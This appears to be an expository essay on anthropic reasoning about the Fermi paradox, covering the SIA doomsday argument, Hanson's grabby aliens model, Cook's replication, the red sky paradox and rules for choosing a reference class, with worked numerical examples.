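| No civilisation has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The first probability in the first column would still be 41 per cent if every factor except the origin of life had the most optimistic value in the literature. The result depends on allowing for extremely slow origins of life, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' estimates also do. But the argument requires only that an empty universe be plausible, and nobody knows enough about the origin of life to rule one out.

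Sandberg and colleagues also conclude that the Fermi observation is "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct. In their estimates, it lowers the median fraction of habitable planets that develop life by a factor of between 7 and about 10^37, but it lowers the median lifetime of civilisations by a factor of about 2 at most.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Let N be 10^21 again, and suppose that p is equally likely to lie in any tenfold range between 10^-60 and 1. Suppose also that q is equally likely to be one half or one in a million. If q is one half, the sky is likely to be empty only if p is below about 2 × 10^-21, which leaves 39.3 of the 60 tenfold ranges. If q is one in a million, p can be as high as 10^-15, which leaves 45. The empty sky raises the probability that q is one in a million only from 50 to about 53 per cent, because most of the possible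 values of p were already low enough to explain what we see.

The empty sky would be more alarming if we knew more about our past. Suppose biologists showed that p was between 10^-18 and 10^-12. If half of all civilisations expanded, we should then see at least 500 of them. We see none, so q would almost certainly be one in a million. Sandberg and colleagues also find that their reassuring conclusion can fail if the uncertainty about past steps is less than about seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance of a civilisation becoming detectable is radically uncertain.

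### The SIA doomsday argument

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence is evidence that civilisations are common, though Sandberg and colleagues don't treat it as such. In *SIA doomsday*, Grace (2010) uses SIA to argue that much of the filter lies ahead. Hanson had accepted SIA partly because it blocks the usual doomsday argument. In *Very Bad News*, he presents Grace's reasoning and says it has drastically increased his estimate of existential risk.

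The argument compares three equally probable worlds, each with three planets:

1. In world 1 the filter comes before life, in world 2 it comes between life and intelligence, and in world 3 it comes between intelligence and the colonisation of space.
2. Only one planet reaches our stage in world 1, and only one in world 2. All three reach it in world 3, because the filter there comes later.
3. We know that we are at our stage, so we could be on any of these five planets.
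4. World 3 contains three of the five planets, so SIA raises its probability from 1/3 to 3/5.

With a million planets in each world instead of three, the probability of world 3 would be 99.9998 per cent.

SIA has the same effect in the example with 10^21 planets. It multiplies the probability of each value of p by p, because a higher p means more people at our stage. Given the empty sky, p can be at most about 2 × 10^-21 if half of civilisations expand, but it can be as high as about 10^-15 if only one in a million does. A low q therefore allows many more people to be in our position, so SIA favours the lower q by a factor of 500,000 and raises its probability to 99.9998 per cent.

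SIA cancels the argument from birth rank but makes doom more likely in the filter argument. Grace explains the difference in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*. In the birth-rank argument, every hypothesis includes exactly one person with your rank, and only the number of other people varies. In the filter argument, the hypotheses also differ in how many people could be you, since we don't know how many other planets have civilisations at our stage.

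Suppose two worlds each contain one person who definitely isn't you. The smaller world also contains one person who could be you, and the larger contains 99. Under SSA, the likelihood of being someone in your position is 1/2 in the smaller world and 99/100 in the larger one, which favors the larger world by a factor of about 2. SIA then multiplies these likelihoods by the total populations, 2 and 100, which raises the factor to 99, so SIA adds to the effect of SSA instead of cancelling it.

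*Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raises and then withdraws the objection that extra civilisations don't increase the number of people who could be us, since we know we are on the Earth and no civilisation on another planet has our exact experiences. Suppose there are four planets, and only one produces people if the filter is early but all four do if it is late. The chance that the Earth produces people is then 1/4 if the filter is early and 1 if it is late. Knowing which planet we are on therefore doesn't remove the evidence for a late filter, because an early filter would probably have left that planet without us.

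*SIA won't doom you*, whose author had at first accepted Grace's argument, raises a better objection. Arguments about the filter depend on when civilisations arise, and we know roughly how old the galaxy is. If civilisations became possible only recently, there could be many at our stage now without any having had time to reach us, and no filter would be needed. But most estimates put the time needed to settle the galaxy at around ten million years, which is short compared with the billions of years that evolution takes. Civilisations on different planets would have to reach our stage at almost the same time for this to explain why we see no others.

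### What other rules and classes imply

Grace's honours thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), compares SIA with SSA and Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC). She finds that SIA and FNC reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction, while the result for SSA varies. FNC usually agrees with SIA because the more people there are in your position, the more likely it is that someone with exactly your memories exists. The exception is when the universe is so large that such a person almost certainly exists anyway.

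Grace explains in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* that where SSA places the Great Filter depends on which stages of development the reference class covers. If the class runs from people like us to our distant descendants, SSA favours a large filter between those stages, which is essentially the doomsday argument. If it extends back to earlier creatures, SSA also favours smaller filters between them and us.

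We can add populations to the same example to see how much this matters. Suppose each civilisation has 10^11 people at our stage, each civilisation that expands has another 10^20 people later, and every planet with life has 10^15 animals with minds. Suppose too that the universe is large enough that someone reaches our stage on every hypothesis.

| Rule and class | Factor in favour of q = one in a million | Probability of q = one in a million, starting from even odds |
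|---|---|---|
| SSA, people at our stage | about 1.15 | 53% |
| SSA, all people including later ones | about 570,000 | 99.9998% |
| SSA, all observers including animals | about 50,000 to 500,000 | over 99.99% |
| SIA | 500,000 | 99.9998% |

If the reference class contains only people at our stage, the empty sky is our only evidence, and we get the same mild result as before. If we narrow the class further, to people at our stage who see an empty sky, the sky is no longer evidence. If we instead widen the class to include later people, those at our stage make up about one in 500 million of it if half of civilisations expand, but one in 1,000 if only one in a million does. Multiplying the ratio of these shares by the factor of 1.15 from the empty sky gives the second row.

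If the reference class includes all observers, the factor depends on which past step is uncertain. If every planet has animals and we don't know how often they evolve into people, animals make up nearly the whole class for either value of q, and SSA gives the same result as SIA. If the uncertain step is the origin of life, and every planet with life produces people, a rarer origin reduces the number of animals and people in the same proportion, so SSA gives no reason to prefer a common origin. The remaining factor of about 50,000 comes almost entirely from the later people, and without them it would be only 1.15.

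Grace concludes that we should think extinction more likely than we otherwise would, if one of the three rules is correct. Her claim about the direction of the change is better supported than any claim about its size. A supporter of SSA who counts only people at our stage reaches almost the same conclusion as Sandberg and colleagues, and the small increase in risk comes from the fact that we see no aliens in the sky.

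### How far SIA lowers our chances

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, calculate the SIA shift in a model that allows for the expansion of the universe and the dates at which planets formed. Civilisations at our stage appear at random places, at a rate set by an unknown number γ. A fraction q of them expand in all directions at a speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light, and occupy every galaxy they reach. People like us can appear only where nobody has already expanded. The number of people in our position is therefore proportional to:

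γ × e^(−γ × q × v³ × s)

The exponential is the fraction of space that is still empty today, and s is a constant that depends on the history of planet formation. Olson and Ord give every tenfold range of γ the same prior probability. Summing the results over all values of γ gives a total proportional to 1 ÷ (q × v³). SIA therefore multiplies the prior probability of each value of q by 1/q, and of each speed v by 1/v³. The constant s cancels out, so the present date doesn't affect the result, which answers much of the objection about time.

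The formula also shows what SIA does to our own chance of expanding. A little algebra gives:

new chance of expanding = 1 ÷ (prior average of 1/q)

If you are certain that half of all civilisations expand, our chance of expanding stays at one half. But suppose you are only 99 per cent confident of this and give the remaining 1 per cent to the hypothesis that one in a million expands. The average of 1/q, where q is the fraction of civilisations that expand, is then about 10,000, so our chance falls from nearly 50 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Under SIA, a small suspicion can become near certainty, so the result depends heavily on the prior probability you give the most pessimistic hypotheses.

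A low chance of expanding need not mean extinction, because civilisations might find travel between galaxies impossible or choose to stay at home. Olson and Ord answer that if q is the product of several independent chances, such as the chance of surviving and the chance of expanding after that, SIA lowers each of them in the same way. They are right, but the size of each reduction depends on the prior for that chance. If you consider every survival rate from 10 to 100 per cent equally likely, SIA lowers the average chance of survival only from 55 to 39 per cent. If you also think that a surviving civilisation's chance of expanding is equally likely to be one half or one in a million, the average chance of expanding falls from about 25 per cent to about one in 500,000. In this case SIA implies that we will probably never spread through space, but it lowers our chance of survival much less.

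The argument also applies only to dangers that all civilisations face and that could leave the sky looking empty. A reader commenting on *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* infers that the argument should make us worry less about AI relative to other dangers. An AI that destroyed its makers and then spread through space would itself be an expanding civilisation, so it couldn't explain why we see none. However, the empty sky could still be explained by AI that caused extinction without spreading.

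The effect on speed is just as large. If the highest practical speed is thought equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent of the speed of light, SIA favours the lower speed by 729 to 1, raising its probability to 99.9 per cent, because slow expansion leaves more room for people like us. A search of the sky that finds no expanding civilisations can reverse this shift, because slow expansion is easier to see, as its light arrives long before the colonists do. In this example, finding nothing in a survey that could detect half of all visible expanding civilisations would reduce the probability of the lower speed to 63 per cent, and finding nothing in a perfect survey would return it to 50 per cent.

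No survey changes the estimate of q in this model. An empty sky suggests that expanding civilisations are rare, but doesn't show whether few civilisations arise or few of them expand. If humanity began to expand, the estimate of q would return to its original prior, but too late to help us plan.

Olson and Ord offer SIA's prediction of low speeds as a way to test it. They argue that if spacecraft prove capable of very high speeds, we should also doubt the prediction of doom, because both predictions follow from the same reasoning. They mention Breakthrough Starshot, a project that aimed to send a probe at 20 per cent of the speed of light. But astronomers have already looked at many galaxies and found no expanding civilisation, and Olson and Ord don't estimate what share of such civilisations those observations should have revealed. If they should have revealed most of them, SIA no longer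 predicts especially low speeds, and fast spacecraft would hardly count against it.

Their calculation also compares the number of observers per unit of volume. An infinite universe contains infinitely many people at our stage whether the filter is early or late, so counting them can't distinguish the two. Comparing densities is a natural solution, but it is a further assumption that a supporter of SIA has to defend.

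### A crowded universe

In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Finnveden (2019) uses SIA to estimate how common expanding civilisations are. He starts with probabilities for the origin of life and intelligence similar to those of Sandberg and colleagues, but makes life less common to avoid favouring his own conclusion. He assumes that civilisations take about 4.5 billion years to evolve, give or take a billion, and that their probes travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light. He then excludes values under which someone would probably have reached our galaxy by now, and weights each remaining value by the number of civilisations like ours that it implies.

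SIA favours common civilisations, while the empty sky sets an upper limit on how common they can be, so most of the probability ends up just below that limit. Finnveden simulates the spread of civilisations from the Big Bang until about 60 billion years after it. By the time our probes arrive, other civilisations have taken, on average, 95 per cent of the space we could reach. Of the 5 per cent that we reach first, others would eventually have occupied 64 per cent if we had not expanded, and 36 per cent would have remained empty. The 64 per cent figure varies between roughly 50 and 80 per cent when he changes his assumptions.

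Sandberg and colleagues, by contrast, find a probability of at least 39 per cent that we are alone in the observable universe. The disagreement is mainly about whether our existence is evidence that civilisations are common. Shulman, commenting on Finnveden's work, doubts the exact figures but accepts that SIA gives an answer within a few orders of magnitude of them.

This crowded universe, in which many civilisations survive and expand, doesn't contradict the SIA doomsday argument, because Finnveden deliberately leaves out the possibility that almost no civilisation expands. He wants to know how our actions could affect the distant future, and they could hardly affect it if expansion were practically impossible. He agrees with Grace that SIA strongly favours almost no civilisation expanding when we allow that possibility. His estimates of what we should expect under SIA therefore assume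 that expansion is reasonably likely.

### Whether we are simulated

Shulman and Bostrom question whether SIA supports the doomsday conclusion. That conclusion depends on the assumption that people with our evidence live only in young civilisations that haven't yet expanded. But a civilisation that survived and spread might run detailed computer simulations of earlier times, and the people in them could have the same evidence as we do. In his simulation argument, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations become able to run such simulations, almost none of those that become able choose to run many, or we are almost certainly in a simulation.

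SIA strongly favours the third possibility. Suppose a civilisation that fills a galaxy simulates a trillion times as many people in our position as the galaxy would contain if it were full of civilisations that never expanded. SIA then favours the surviving civilisation by a trillion to one, other things being equal. Even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that such simulations were possible, the odds would still be a million to one. Under SIA, we would then probably be simulated by a civilisation that passed the filter, and we could infer little about how many unsimulated civilisations pass it. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* also finds that SIA no longer implies doom once the model includes simulations of people like us.

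This reply assumes that computers can produce conscious people, that those people can't tell they are simulated, and that surviving civilisations devote enough of their resources to simulating people at our stage. None of these assumptions is certain, but a supporter of the SIA doomsday argument can't easily dismiss the reply for that reason, because the argument itself gives great weight to unlikely hypotheses on which there are many people like us.

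The reply offers less reassurance than it seems to. Simulating a civilisation spread across many galaxies would take far more computation than simulating a single planet, so most simulations of people like us might end before anyone in them left their planet. If so, our own civilisation would probably still not spread. If we are not simulated, the simulated people are no longer among those who could be us, and the SIA doomsday argument applies as before. That case may also matter more for our decisions, because an unsimulated civilisation could affect a much larger future than a simulated one.

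## Why we appear early in cosmic history

Nobody can evolve independently in a place that colonists already occupy, so expanding civilisations would affect both how many people like us appear and when. Hanson and three colleagues use this to explain why we seem to have appeared so early.

The universe is 13.8 billion years old. About three-quarters of stars are red dwarfs, which have between a tenth and a half of the Sun's mass and use up their hydrogen far more slowly. The smallest will last about 10 trillion years, so we live in roughly the first 0.1 per cent of the time that stars will shine. Astronomers have found many rocky planets at the right distance from red dwarfs for liquid water. If these planets can support observers, most opportunities for observers to exist are still to come.

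Hard steps make our early appearance look much stranger, because most civilisations should then arise on the planets that stay habitable longest, and late in those planets' habitable periods. Suppose a planet stays habitable for a trillion years and a civilisation requires six hard steps. If the planet produces a civilisation, the hard-steps formula gives a chance of 0.014^6, or less than one in 100 billion, that it does so in the first 14 billion years.

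*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* calculates our place in the order in which civilisations appear, allowing for when stars form, how long they last, and the stellar explosions that made much of the early universe unsafe. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we are among the first 1 per cent of civilisations on nearly every assumption that Hanson and his colleagues tried. If no planet stays habitable for longer than 10 billion years and there are six hard steps, we are still among the first 11 per cent or so. Treating small stars as less suitable hardly changes our place, even if a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass counts for only a thousandth as much as the Sun. For our early appearance not to be puzzling, we would have to assume that there were few hard steps and that hardly any planets stay habitable much longer than ours.

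### A deadline for late arrivals

Hanson and his colleagues suggest that most civilisations that would otherwise arise late never will, because expanding civilisations will have filled space by then. If so, we appear at a typical time among the civilisations that do arise.

The model assumes that all expanding civilisations spread at the same speed and visibly change the space they occupy. Each keeps its territory unless another displaces it, and new ones start only in unoccupied space. Given these assumptions, three numbers determine the pattern of where and when civilisations appear and spread.

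| Parameter | Evidence for it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How steeply the chance of an expanding civilisation rises with time | The number of hard steps in the Earth's history | As the 6th power of time, or plausibly anything from the 3rd to the 12th |
| How often expanding civilisations appear | Our own date | Known to within a factor of about two |
| How fast they expand | The empty sky | More than half the speed of light |

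To estimate how often expanding civilisations appear, Hanson and his colleagues assume that our date is a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin. They think this is reasonable even if we never expand. If you were on a strange planet and judged from how things fell that you could jump 1.3 metres, you could infer that its gravity was weak without jumping. In the same way, the date when we could start expanding is evidence about when others do.

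The speed estimate relies on slow expansion being easier to see, as in Olson and Ord's model. Civilisations that expand slowly would appear as huge altered regions in the sky, but almost any fast-expanding ones close enough for us to see would already have reached us, and we would not have evolved. Since we see no such regions, expansion speeds below about a third of the speed of light are very unlikely in the model.

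These estimates imply that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. There is about one for every million galaxies, and each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand, they will probably meet another civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years. Civilisations that never expand could be more common, but Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect another to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 of them for every one that expands. If each lasts a million years, the ratio would have to be above 10 million for us to expect one to be active there now.

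These estimates assume that expanding civilisations exist. The rate at which they appear in the model is chosen to make our date typical, so this typicality is not evidence that the model is true. The case for the model depends on whether a deadline explains our date better than other hypotheses do, which depends on the reference class.

### Whom the model counts

Treating our date as a random draw from the dates of civilisations is a form of SSA, as Tristan Cook points out in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. Cook identifies the reference class as observers in civilisations that have not yet expanded. It includes people on a planet orbiting a red dwarf a trillion years from now, but excludes everyone born after their civilisation starts to spread.

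An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of reference class matters. Suppose that if no civilisation ever expands, 10,000 civilisations arise in some large region of space, ten of them at around our date. If civilisations do expand, they have taken half of the region by around our date, so only five arise at that time, and only 20 ever arise before the region is full. Each civilisation has 10^11 members before any expansion, and the expanding ones have 10^22 later members in total.

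| Rule and class | Effect on the odds that civilisations expand | Probability, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, people in civilisations that have not expanded | 250 to 1 in favour | 99.6% |
| SSA, all people | 20 million to 1 against | 0.000005% |
| SSA, only people in young civilisations at around our date | none | 50% |
| SIA | 2 to 1 against | 33% |

In Hanson's reference class, a quarter of the members live around our date if civilisations expand, compared with one in a thousand if they don't. If the class also includes the members of expanding civilisations, they outnumber everyone else so heavily that we become extremely unusual, which is the universal doomsday argument again. *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* (Barta 2023) also uses anthropic reasoning to argue against Hanson's hypothesis.

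Hanson's argument requires a reference class that includes people who live a trillion years from now but excludes people in expanding civilisations. A defender could say that people in expanding civilisations don't belong because they know that they live in one, so they could not mistake their situation for ours. But people a trillion years from now will also know when they live, so the same reasoning would exclude them. Without them we are not early, and there is nothing for a deadline to explain. It is hard to think of a principle that excludes only people in expanding civilisations without assuming the answer.

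SIA avoids the choice of reference class, but it also removes the puzzle. Under SIA, only the number of people in our position matters, and civilisations that arise a trillion years later don't affect that number. In the example, SIA counts slightly against expansion, because colonists have taken half the places where people like us could have evolved. Oddly, Hanson's argument about our date depends on rejecting SIA, which he had earlier accepted. The paper mentions SIA only to note that it favours more civilisations that fail to expand for each one that succeeds.

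Cook also objects that the argument uses two reference classes. Hanson and his colleagues estimate the number of hard steps by comparing us with observers on planets that stay habitable for about as long as the Earth, but they judge how early we are by comparing us with civilisations on planets of all kinds. If we use only planets like ours for both, we are not especially early, because few stars will form after the next 50 billion years or so, and such planets don't stay habitable for long after their stars form.

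If we use planets of all kinds throughout, our position is evidence against there being many hard steps. Suppose that there is no deadline and that equal numbers of planets stay habitable for 5 billion and for 100 billion years. With one hard step, about one civilisation in 21 arises on a short-lived planet like ours, but with six hard steps only one in 64 million does. The kind of planet we live on then favours one hard step over six by about 3 million to 1, while the timing of our arrival on the Earth favours six over one by only about 2 to 1. Few hard steps, short-lived planets and a deadline are therefore rival explanations of our position, so we have to compare all three.

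### Cook's replication

Cook made this comparison with a model in which expanding civilisations may or may not exist. He assigned prior probabilities to the number and difficulty of hard steps, the chance of passing any try-once steps, the longest time a planet can stay habitable, and how suitable the early universe was for life. The average waiting time for each hard step ranged from a billion years to 10^20 billion years, with each tenfold range equally likely. His prior for habitability gave less weight to planets that stay habitable much longer than Earth. He also assumed that at least 1 per cent of civilisations expand, with a median speed of half the speed of light.

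He used three versions of the prior, which differ in how many hard steps they make likely. The middle version gives about an even chance that fewer than one civilisation arises, on average, in a volume the size of the observable universe. This is similar to the uncertainty Sandberg and colleagues found when they reconsidered the Drake equation.

He then conditioned on our existing 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, on our planet having been habitable for about 4.5 billion years and remaining so for about another billion, and on our seeing no expanding civilisations. The table gives the resulting probability that we are alone in the observable universe.

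| Rule and class | Few hard steps likely | Middle prior | Many hard steps likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, civilisations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With the middle prior and Hanson's own reference class, SSA gives about 85 per cent confidence that there are no expanding civilisations in our future light cone, the part of space and time that a signal from here could reach. Hanson and his colleagues concluded the opposite. SIA makes it almost certain that there are many such civilisations.

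The SSA result differs from Hanson's because our date can be made typical more simply than by a deadline. If no planet stays habitable for much longer than the Earth, the late civilisations never arise. Cook's calculation strongly favours this explanation. He also tried a prior that made it very likely that some planets stay habitable for more than 10 billion years, which left this explanation with only a 0.3 per cent chance. SSA raised that to 55 per cent, multiplying the odds by about 400, and the probability that we are alone was still 58 per cent.

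The result changes if we are certain that planets near long-lived stars can support advanced life, because short-lived planets are then no longer a possible explanation. Cook says we should then conclude that there are probably expanding civilisations in our future light cone, but his figures support a weaker claim. When he assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, and spread the other probabilities evenly, the probability of being alone was still 59 per cent. It fell to 40 per cent when he conditioned only on our not living inside an expanding civilisation's territory, which allows for one being visible in the sky but unnoticed. The calculation implied more expanding civilisations when he assumed that planets can stay habitable for longer. A small number of hard steps can still make our early appearance less unusual, so even certainty about red dwarfs is not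 enough to restore Hanson's conclusion.

SIA implies a crowded universe, as in Finnveden's estimates, but again only assuming that expansion is not extremely rare. If Cook had allowed for as few as one in a trillion civilisations expanding, SIA would have given much more weight to a universe full of civilisations that never spread.

Of the million combinations of values that Cook drew at random, the same one had the highest likelihood under both SIA and SSA with Hanson's class. In that world, there are five hard steps, red dwarfs have no habitable planets, and 2.5 per cent of civilisations expand. About 7,000 expanding civilisations arise in each volume the size of the observable universe, and they already occupy 22 per cent of it. SSA still gives most of its probability to our being alone, because many hypotheses with no other civilisations fit the evidence fairly well and together outweigh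 the best one.

### Why we don't have a red sun

The rival explanation is that red dwarfs are poorly suited to observers. The Sun is not a red dwarf, which is some evidence for this, independent of our early date. If red dwarfs were suitable, we might expect to orbit one.

Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Wolf (2017), in *Why do we find ourselves around a yellow star*, treat our position near a yellow star as a slight anomaly of a kind that chance regularly produces. They conclude that observers like us are most likely to live near stars like the Sun or slightly smaller orange ones, even if red dwarfs have more habitable planets. They also think such observers are more likely to live now than in the distant future.

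Kipping (2021), in *Formulation and Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox*, finds our position more surprising. He estimates that red dwarfs are about five times as common as Sun-like stars, which he defines to include stars somewhat larger and smaller than the Sun. Red dwarfs also last about 20 times as long on average. If observers arise at a high rate, nearly every habitable planet has them, so only the number of stars matters. About one inhabited planet in six then orbits a Sun-like star. If observers arise at a low rate, the star's lifetime matters too, and the share falls to about one in 100.

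Kipping thinks the high rate is less plausible, because it fits poorly with how late we appeared on the Earth and with the lack of any sign of other civilizations. His low rate amounts to a single hard step. If there were three hard steps, a planet that lasts 20 times as long as another would be 8,000 times as likely to produce observers, so only about one inhabited planet in 40,000 would orbit a Sun-like star.

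He considers four explanations, more than one of which could be true. We may simply be unusual. Intelligence may evolve at least 100 times more slowly near red dwarfs, where flares are common and many planets always keep the same side towards the star. Their planets may remain suitable for less than a fifth as long as those of Sun-like stars, perhaps because young red dwarfs are bright enough to give their planets a permanent runaway greenhouse effect. Or habitable planets may be at least 100 times rarer near red dwarfs, although surveys have found about one roughly Earth-sized planet in the temperate zone for every six red dwarfs surveyed. That result is weak evidence about the smallest red dwarfs, which are the most numerous but hard to observe.

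### Counting planets, civilisations or people

Kipping also objects to the way Haqq-Misra and colleagues weight stars by their lifetimes. If a planet near a Sun-like star has a 5 per cent chance of producing observers, their weighting would give a planet that lasted 100 times as long a 500 per cent chance, which is impossible. The correct figure is about 99 per cent.

This objection is right if we count planets that have observers at some time. But if new civilisations can keep arising on the same planet, the longer-lived planet produces 100 times as many on average, and weighting by lifetime gives the correct answer. Counting people gives a third answer. Suppose only one civilisation arises on each planet and keeps a constant population until the planet becomes uninhabitable. A civilisation on the short-lived planet has about half the planet's lifetime left on average, while one on the long-lived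 planet usually has most of a much longer lifetime left.

| What we count | Weight of the long-lived planet relative to the short-lived one |
|---|---|
| Planets with observers | about 20 |
| Civilisations | 100 |
| People, with constant populations | about 3,200 |

Hanson and his colleagues give each civilisation the same weight, which is correct under SSA only if civilisations have about the same number of members before they expand. Cook makes this assumption explicitly. If civilisations on long-lived planets stay there for billions of years, they have far more members than ours has had, and our position looks even stranger when we count people instead of civilisations. If every civilisation either expands or dies out within a few thousand years, it makes little difference whether we count people or civilisations. We don't know how long civilisations last, so we can't be sure how strong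 the puzzle is even after choosing a reference class.

### Our star and our date together

Kipping (2025), in *Solar Hegemony*, combines the two puzzles by simulating the birth and death of a million stars and calculating how likely a random observer is to live at our date and near a star with the Sun's mass. He assumes that a planet needs 3 billion years to produce observers, and he gives equal weight to every suitable star older than that. The table uses his figures to compare three explanations with luck.

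| Explanation | How much better it predicts our date and star than luck does |
|---|---|
| Stars below some minimum mass have no observers | about 1,600 times |
| Planets stop being suitable after some fixed time | about 49 times |
| Something stops observers arising anywhere after some date | about 23 times |

A deadline such as Hanson's explains why we appear so early, but not why we live near a star as large as the Sun. The evidence is therefore about 70 times less likely under a deadline than under the hypothesis that small stars have no observers. Kipping considers it geologically reasonable that planets stay habitable for 10 billion years. On that assumption, he finds with 95 per cent confidence that stars with less than 0.34 of the Sun's mass do not produce observers, which would exclude about two-thirds of all stars. He adds that simple life is probably absent there too, since it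 would be strange if it could begin near these stars but never develop into observers.

These figures overstate the case against a deadline. The factor of 1,600 is an average over all possible minimum masses up to the Sun's, and the masses just below the Sun's contribute most to it. Few people would have proposed so high a minimum if the Sun had been smaller. The model also leaves out hard steps. Including them would make our early date more surprising, so a deadline would have more to explain. If a deadline cuts off the future, the long lives of red dwarfs no longer matter. By Kipping's 2021 count, our situation would then be a roughly one-in-six outcome instead of one in 100 or rarer, which is hardly puzzling.

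Hanson and colleagues object that explanations based on the problems of red dwarfs assume that advanced life has to develop much as it did on Earth. Many planets may be covered by oceans, for example, and most of the usual problems with red dwarfs would matter less there. To explain why we appear early, these problems would have to exclude nearly all red dwarfs, since we would still be early even if life strongly favoured larger stars. A deadline would explain our earliness however life develops. But this advantage is limited, because the deadline explanation requires both expanding civilisations and habitable red dwarfs, and nobody has observed either.

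Because our star is not a red dwarf, Brewer and colleagues conclude only that life near red dwarfs may be uncommon, but they find that it could still be spread far into the future.

Kipping acknowledges that someone might give a much higher prior to a universe in which all stars have observers, because it contains far more observers. He calls such a strong prior dogmatic and leaves the matter to philosophers. But SIA requires this prior, which cancels his result because the same number of people live near Sun-like stars today whether or not red dwarfs have observers. The result is not fully cancelled only if civilisations expand, since some from red dwarfs would then have occupied places where people like us could have evolved. This is why Cook finds that SIA also favours a universe without long-lived habitable planets.

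## Rules for choosing a reference class or doing without one

The conclusions of the doomsday argument and the argument about the Great Filter depend on the reference class, as does what we can infer from when we live and which star we orbit. Some philosophers have therefore looked for a rule for choosing the right class, and others for a way of reasoning that doesn't need one.

### The widest class and the narrowest

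The simplest rule is to include all intelligent observers, a set Bostrom (2005) calls the universal reference class. This class gives the doomsday argument its full strength because it includes everyone who will ever live. It also implies that most of the Great Filter is ahead of us, since people at our stage would be a tiny minority if it were behind us. But if the universe is large and animals don't count as observers, it also implies that the evolution of human intelligence is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve.

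Bostrom's story Serpent's Advice shows the problem with this rule most clearly. Adam and Eve are the first two humans, and they know that if Eve has a child, they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry, because if Eve conceives, they will be the first two of billions, but if she doesn't, they will be the only people who ever live. If a pregnancy would lead to ten billion people in total, being one of the first two is five billion times as likely if Eve doesn't conceive. Even if biology gave a 90 per cent chance of pregnancy, using the universal class would lower it to about one in 550 million. The calculation is the same as in the doomsday argument, but it is harder to accept here, because we know how pregnancy works, and the chance of it doesn't depend on how many descendants a child would have.

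The minimal class, at the other extreme, contains only the observer-moments that you can't tell apart from your own. Someone with a pain in his toe is not in the same minimal class as someone with a pain in his finger. Every observer-moment in your minimal class has your birth rank, so the likelihood of having that rank is 1 however many people live later. This blocks the doomsday argument and the serpent's argument in the Adam and Eve thought experiment.

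But it also blocks good inferences, as in Carlsmith's example of the red jackets. In *Observation Selection Theory*, another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom proves that your evidence can't change the odds between two hypotheses if both guarantee that someone has exactly that evidence.

The universe may be so large that someone has exactly your evidence whichever theory is true. If so, using the minimal reference class makes nearly all evidence useless, because it gives us no reason to favour a theory on which most observers see what we see over one on which hardly any do. We could learn nothing about how easily intelligence evolves from clever octopuses, or about the Great Filter from an empty sky.

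### Letting the class vary

Bostrom looks for a class between these extremes. He starts from the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, that you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. He then relativises the class, which means letting it vary from one observer-moment to another. For example, Adam and Eve's class before they know whether Eve is pregnant might contain only moments at which people don't yet know. This would exclude their descendants, who all know the answer, so the serpent's argument would fail.

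Bostrom's Observation Equation gives the probability of a hypothesis once you have chosen a class:

P(h | e) = (1 ÷ γ) × Σ [P(wσ) ÷ |Ωα ∩ Ω(wσ)|]

The sum covers every possible observer-moment σ that belongs to both Ωh and Ωe.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | Your present observer-moment |
| h, e | The hypothesis, and your evidence |
| σ | Any possible observer-moment |
| wσ | The possible world that contains σ |
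| P(wσ) | The prior probability you give to that world |
| Ωh, Ωe | All possible observer-moments of which h is true, and all those of which e is true |
| Ωα | All possible observer-moments in your reference class |
| Ω(wσ) | All observer-moments in the world wσ |
| Ωα ∩ Ω(wσ) | The members of your class that exist in that world; the bars around it mean their number |
| γ | A constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 |

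The equation divides the prior probability of each world equally among the members of your class in that world, then adds up the shares of the members who have your evidence. For a single world, this multiplies the prior by n ÷ r, the likelihood under SSA. If you don't divide the prior, you get SIA.

A more detailed version of the bearded-man example shows the effect of changing the reference class. A machine tosses a fair coin. On heads, it creates a man with a black beard and a man with a white one, in separate rooms. On tails, it creates only the man with the black beard. Each man spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on, when he can see his beard in a mirror. Each hour counts as one observer-moment.

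Suppose the lights are on and you see that your beard is black. If the reference class contains all observer-moments, it has four members on heads and two on tails, and one member has your evidence in each case. Heads gets a weight of 1/2 ÷ 4 = 1/8 and tails gets 1/2 ÷ 2 = 1/4, so the probability of heads is 1/3. If the class contains only moments at which someone knows that he has a black beard, it has one member either way, so heads and tails get equal weight and the probability of heads is 1/2.

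This avoids the shift that leads to the doomsday argument, but it makes the man's opinions at different times disagree, as the table shows.

| Rule | Probability of heads in the dark | The same, supposing that your beard is black | Probability of heads in the light, when you see that it is black |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, one class for all moments | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| SSA, separate classes for separate states of knowledge | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
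| SIA | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Ordinarily, your probability for tails on the supposition that your beard is black should match your probability for tails once you learn that it is. With separate classes, the two differ, and a bookmaker could exploit this. In the dark, he sells you a ticket that pays £6 if the coin landed tails, with the sale cancelled if your beard turns out to be white. You give tails a probability of 2/3 if your beard is black, so you pay £4, which you consider a fair price. When the lights come on and you see a black beard, you give tails a probability of only 1/2, so you sell the ticket back to him for £3 and lose £1 however the coin landed.

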